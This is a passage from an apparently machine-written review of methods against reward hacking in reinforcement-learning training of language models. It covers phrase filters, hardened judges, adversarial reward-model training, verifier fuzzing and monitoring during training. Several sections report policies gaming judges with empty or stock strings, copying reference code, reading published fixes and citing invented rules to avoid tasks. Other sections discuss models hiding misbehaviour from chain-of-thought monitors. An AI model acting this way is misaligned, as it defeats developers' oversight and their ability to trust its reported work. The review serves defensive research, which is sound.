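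Recall is also easy to misjudge for a simple filter. A rule against "Thought process:" catches every answer that consists of that phrase, but no other exploit. In the lie-detector experiments, the recall that made policies honest was measured over all the lies in the data. The equivalent for a phrase filter is the share of exploits it catches out of all those the policy could learn to write, which the developer usually doesn't know. A small KL penalty makes the problem worse because it gives the policy more room to reach the exploits the filter misses.

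Simple rules are more promising when they check something the task requires. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast GPU programs to replace standard operations in the PyTorch library. Policies sometimes copied the original PyTorch code, or replaced only the trivial operations and left the slow ones alone. The developers then added a rule that gives zero reward to any response containing one of PyTorch's functional operators. Because a complete solution doesn't need these operators, the rule should rarely reject a complete solution, and rewording doesn't get around it. However, a useful partial solution also gets zero reward.

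*Kevin* also moved to a larger starting model, because smaller ones often hacked on problems they couldn't solve. This has much the same effect as using easier problems.

Other projects on GPU programs combine simple rules with a model that can interpret the code. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used automatic code analysis together with an LLM that looks for hacks. Their training raised the share of correct programs from 43.7% to 77.0%, but this gain reflects the whole training set-up, so it's unclear how much the checks contributed. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a checking model examines a program whenever the reward jumps sharply. The model is given the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks, and the developers add new hacks as they find them. This should recognise variations better than a list of phrases, but an exploit that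 raised the reward gradually might never trigger the check.

Some exploits are ordinary actions in the wrong context. *MiMo-V2.6* describes coding agents that were supposed to repair a bug but instead installed a newer version of the software and read the published fix. Installing a package is normal in programming, so a filter that matched only the command would reject a lot of legitimate work. The developers prepared the environments before training, screened them for exploits, audited the agents throughout, and added examples of good behaviour to an earlier stage of training.

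## Is it better to repair the judge or keep the filter out of the reward?

A fixed filter leaves the judge's weakness in place and blocks only some of the responses that exploit it. A developer can instead retrain the judge so that those responses stop earning reward. The developer can also keep the filter out of the reward, use it only to monitor the run, and intervene when its flags reveal an exploit.

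### Retraining the judge on empty openings

After their run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge. They started with 160,000 responses graded by a larger model, then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 randomly chosen questions from that set. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically a statement of what the problem asks for, and labelled it wrong. Then they fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on all 180,000 examples. None of the added sentences overlapped with the ten strings they used for testing.

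Both retrained judges rejected those ten strings almost every time. The smaller one also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply become more likely to reject everything.

An older judge helps to isolate the effect of the 20,000 added examples, because its developers fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on only the original 160,000. Li and colleagues later tested both judges on strings from their own search. The table shows how often each judge accepted an empty answer. In the last two rows, a problem counts if the judge wrongly accepted any string in the pool.

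| Strings | Questions | Without the added examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | Open-ended reasoning | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| "Thought process:" | Open-ended reasoning | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Pool from Li and colleagues | Competition maths | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Pool from Li and colleagues | Grade-school arithmetic | 9.2% | 8.9% |

The added examples worked well against strings that resembled them but made little difference against the other pool. A retrained judge can therefore miss exploits unlike the examples it was trained on, just as a filter built from a list of known exploits can miss new ones.

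### Training runs with a hardened judge

Li and colleagues fine-tuned several judges to reject the team's exploit strings. Half of the 10,000 training examples were correct answers with messy text in front. The other half were exploit strings on their own, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. The messy correct answers teach the judge that odd text doesn't make an answer wrong. An input filter can't learn this, because it doesn't check whether the answer is right.

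Hardening cut Qwen3-30B's false-acceptance rate on strings from other model families from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the model still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. The same recipe left Omni-Judge's rate at 32%, compared with 30% before. That rate fell to 10% only when the researchers gave equal weight to nine kinds of string.

Omni-Judge's results varied greatly with the choice of strings. It rejected 16.5% of correct answers after hardening with five strings. When it was hardened with fifty, most of them from just two of the nine kinds, it accepted held-out strings on 99.9% of problems, far more than before any hardening. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who repairs a judge has to retest it from scratch.

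To test whether hardening still works during training, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, on 500 competition maths problems. Each run had 500 steps of 16 responses each, or 8,000 in total. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

| Ten runs with each judge | Original Qwen3-30B | Hardened Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
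| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong responses accepted per run, on average | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Share of all responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs that ended with very short responses | 5 | 2 |

On grade-school arithmetic, collapses fell from three runs in ten to none.

Empty responses were the main exploit, making up 88% of the original judge's false acceptances across both datasets. With the hardened judge, the number of falsely accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74, even though the hardening strings did not cover this exploit. A list of banned phrases would not have generalised like this. But a one-line rule against empty responses would also have blocked most of the original judge's false acceptances. Li and colleagues compared the hardened judge only with the original one, not with a filter.

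Hardening may also help larger policies less. In three runs with a seven-billion-parameter policy, the original judge wrongly accepted 96, 164 and 191 responses. None of these runs reached the threshold for collapse, so hardening would have had less to fix. A similar experiment with Omni-Judge was uninformative because the small policy never found that judge's weaknesses. The positive results therefore come from one judge, which Li and colleagues hardened only once.

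### A better judge is still a fixed target

A reward of zero from a hardened judge has the same effect on the policy as a reward of zero from a filter. Like the filter, the hardened judge doesn't change during the run, and any exploit it still accepts keeps its full reward. Hardening protects a run only if the policy rarely writes the remaining exploits or if they seldom succeed.

For short strings, Qwen3-30B seems to have reached that point. A policy that solves 15% of problems gets far more reward from honest attempts than from a string that works on 0.4% of them. Li and colleagues also repeated their search on the hardened judge and found no string that fooled it. They found none for the hardened Omni-Judge either, but that is weaker evidence because, even before hardening, a search of Omni-Judge's own predictions had found no string that worked on more than one problem.

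The search covers only strings of up to seven tokens, and policies can find other kinds of exploit. When General-Verifier was the judge, policies wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier filled in an answer and accepted it. Hardening the judge on short strings might not have prevented this. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, and those policies learned to cite an invented rule against doing the task.

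An automated attacker can search more widely. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained one with reinforcement learning. For any response that the target reward model scored above the average for its prompt, the attacker's reward was

(target model's score) − λ · (second reward model's score),

where λ is usually greater than 1. This favours responses that the target model overrates and the second model scores very low. The attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, with responses such as text without any punctuation or text with random words in the middle.

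Bukharin and colleagues then paired successful attacks with normal, above-average responses and labelled the normal ones as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. The resulting reward models allowed three times as many RLHF steps without reward hacking as conventional ones did.

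Attacking each repaired model makes this a stronger test than a single round of hardening. But the attacker looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it is unlikely to find a flaw that both share. When the attacks stop working, the target may have become robust, or it may have only the flaws it shares with the other model. In one experiment, the two models differed only in the random order of their training data, which makes shared flaws quite likely.

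The same study suggests that disagreement between models is a poor filter for ordinary responses. On those, the correlation between disagreement and the true score was only −0.05, so rejecting responses on which the models disagreed would have been little better than rejecting them at random. On the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70. A developer who tested such a filter on the starting policy's outputs would therefore find it useless, even though it could become useful once the policy had moved far enough from normal text.

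A developer could also keep retraining the judge while the policy trains, so that the policy isn't optimising against a fixed judge. Someone would then have to recognise each new exploit to label it. If another model provides the labels, retraining would not teach the judge to catch exploits that model misses. Rewards from different stages of the run would also no longer be comparable, so a rising score would be harder to interpret.

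### Testing the verifier before training

When the judge is a program, a developer can check it for bugs before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this with fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote verifiers with typical bugs for simple maths, code and tool calls (structured requests to other software), along with a stricter version of each. A fuzzer then generated flawed answers. Any answer that the buggy version accepted but the strict one rejected indicated a possible exploit.

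The buggy maths verifier accepted any answer in which the first number was correct, even if the final answer was wrong. It accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a stricter comparison of numbers eliminated the remaining errors. Testing repairs step by step shows a developer which ones are worth making.

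Ray also tested how easily an optimiser could find the bugs. A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring answer templates reached an average reward of 0.97 with the buggy maths verifier, but only 15% of its answers were correct by the strict verifier's standard. When the search used the strict verifier, both figures were 76%. Even picking templates at random from the pool found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

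These are toy experiments with planted bugs, and Ray trained no language models. The pool also contained many exploits, so the speed of discovery is weak evidence about a real policy. A fuzzer can show what a verifier accepts but not how often a policy would write it, so Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure would be a useful addition.

Ray's tests of existing software show how a low error rate can mislead. A validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but it had failed to parse any of them. A widely used maths checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number in prose but not in the required final-answer format, so whether they count as wrong depends on how strict the developer wants to be. A second checker rejected these ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers, but it could not parse 24 of the 100 inputs, compared with 10 for the first. It might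 therefore reject correct answers in formats outside the test set, which would bring back the problem of false rejections.

### Screening updates by their likely effect

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) screens each new experience by what learning from it would do to the agent, whereas filters usually judge a response by what it contains. An experience is one action, together with the situation it was taken in, the reward and the next situation. The method makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the agent's current model of rewards to estimate how well each copy would do. If the copy trained with the new experience is estimated to do worse, the method discards that experience.

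In one of their small simulated worlds, the agent's task is to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. The agent scores highest by pressing it repeatedly, which moves the box down. The method discards experiences that would steer the agent towards this, because the reward model learned from earlier data without the fault. In a variant where collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with the task, the method accepts those experiences.

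Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the true value, learning from an accepted experience lowers true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up over a long run.

Across four simulated worlds and three robot-control tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward. None of the experiments used a language model. Training two copies to check one experience would take a great deal of compute for a large model, although the program skips the check when the reward is close to the predicted reward. The method also needs initial data without any hacks. In the four simulated worlds, the researchers got this data from versions with the loophole removed. A developer who could remove the loophole from a real task would presumably train on the repaired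 version.

### Using flags to stop a run

A developer can use a detector outside the reward to find out that a run has gone wrong. The developer can then stop the run, learn how the exploit works, remove it and restart from an earlier checkpoint. In the coding task of Wong, Engels and Nanda, removing the exploit would mean running the tests where the policy's code can't overwrite them. A hack would then fail even if it came with a reassuring explanation that might get it past a monitor.

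Some exploits are harder to repair. If the judge is a language model that overrates self-praise, the only thing to fix is the judge itself. Flagging then helps with hardening, because the flagged responses provide the examples for retraining. People can check these examples before they affect the policy, so a false flag takes some of their time instead of discouraging a good answer, as it would if the filter were part of the reward.

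The main drawback is that the reward stays wrong until someone acts. If the developer notices the exploit late, much of the run may be wasted, and a large run is expensive to stop even briefly. In 2026 OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks amid concern about misalignment in its unreleased models. Small loopholes may also be too numerous to repair one at a time, which is partly why an automatic penalty is appealing.

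Leaving the detector out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure to evade it. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a policy that the detector misses. If the developer does ten runs and keeps the one with the fewest flags, the chance of keeping such a policy rises to as much as 10%. A penalty in the reward can have a far larger effect. With β = 0.1, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of an evasive response by about 22,000 at the KL optimum.

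Repairs also increase the share of remaining exploits that the detector misses, because the developer fixes the ones it flags. After several rounds, few flags may mean either that the environment is clean or that the detector misses the problems that remain. Telling these apart requires occasional checks by people or by a different kind of detector.

A detector that relies on a model's written reasoning can also lose accuracy when no one trains against it, because the model has changed for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase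 control over written reasoning. These are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring its models' activity inside the company. The system uses activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Its stated purpose is to let people intervene before an incident escalates, which doesn't require the system's flags to enter the reward. The document also treats monitoring without encouraging evasion as a problem in its own right.

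Two OpenAI documents give flags a similar role. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as a way to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. If flags are to serve as evidence in such documentation, training the policy to avoid them would weaken that evidence.

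Developers can easily put a detector into the reward by accident. OpenAI has a policy against scoring the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but an automated search found that the company had scored it in some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

### Training the correction instead of the first attempt

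"Add, don't replace" is a 2025 proposal for getting the benefit of training against a monitor while preserving the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of a policy's actions. The developer responds to each flagged action with a request to try again without misbehaving, then trains only the second attempt against the monitor, leaving the first out of the update entirely. The trained policy should therefore still misbehave visibly 5% of the time, and the deployed system can catch those cases and ask for a correction.

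The same weights produce both attempts, so training on the second can change the first. Under the proposal, the developer watches the 5% flag rate and, if it falls, can move the new training into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system loads only when it needs a correction. But the rate could fall because the policy behaves better or because it hides its misbehaviour better, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

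The policy also learns to produce second attempts that pass the monitor, so a correction that passes is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a first attempt that does. In the closest experiment, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy to correct invented claims. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model as a safeguard, which would make sense here too.

### Which detectors to train on

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues against a blanket ban. All the main methods for aligning language models already train on some proxy for good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge, and the essay's author thinks the resulting models are mostly well behaved. The essay quotes Neel Nanda's argument that there is no fundamental reason why training on a model's outputs is acceptable but training on its internals is not, and that the answer depends on evidence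 researchers don't yet have. It also accepts the main objection, that training against a detector rewards hidden misbehaviour along with good behaviour. It concludes that developers should probably train on some proxies, perhaps many, and reserve others for evaluation.

The objection is fairly weak for simple input filters. A perplexity threshold or a list of phrases is a poor independent check, so a developer loses little by using it in the reward. If such a filter has few false rejections and covers an exploit that the policy often writes, it may be worth using until the developer can properly repair the judge. A good probe or LLM monitor is more valuable outside the reward, where the developer can use it to check whether the repair worked.

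The reserved detector also has to differ enough from whatever the policy trains on. In Wong and colleagues' runs, even LLM monitors that were not used in training became less accurate.
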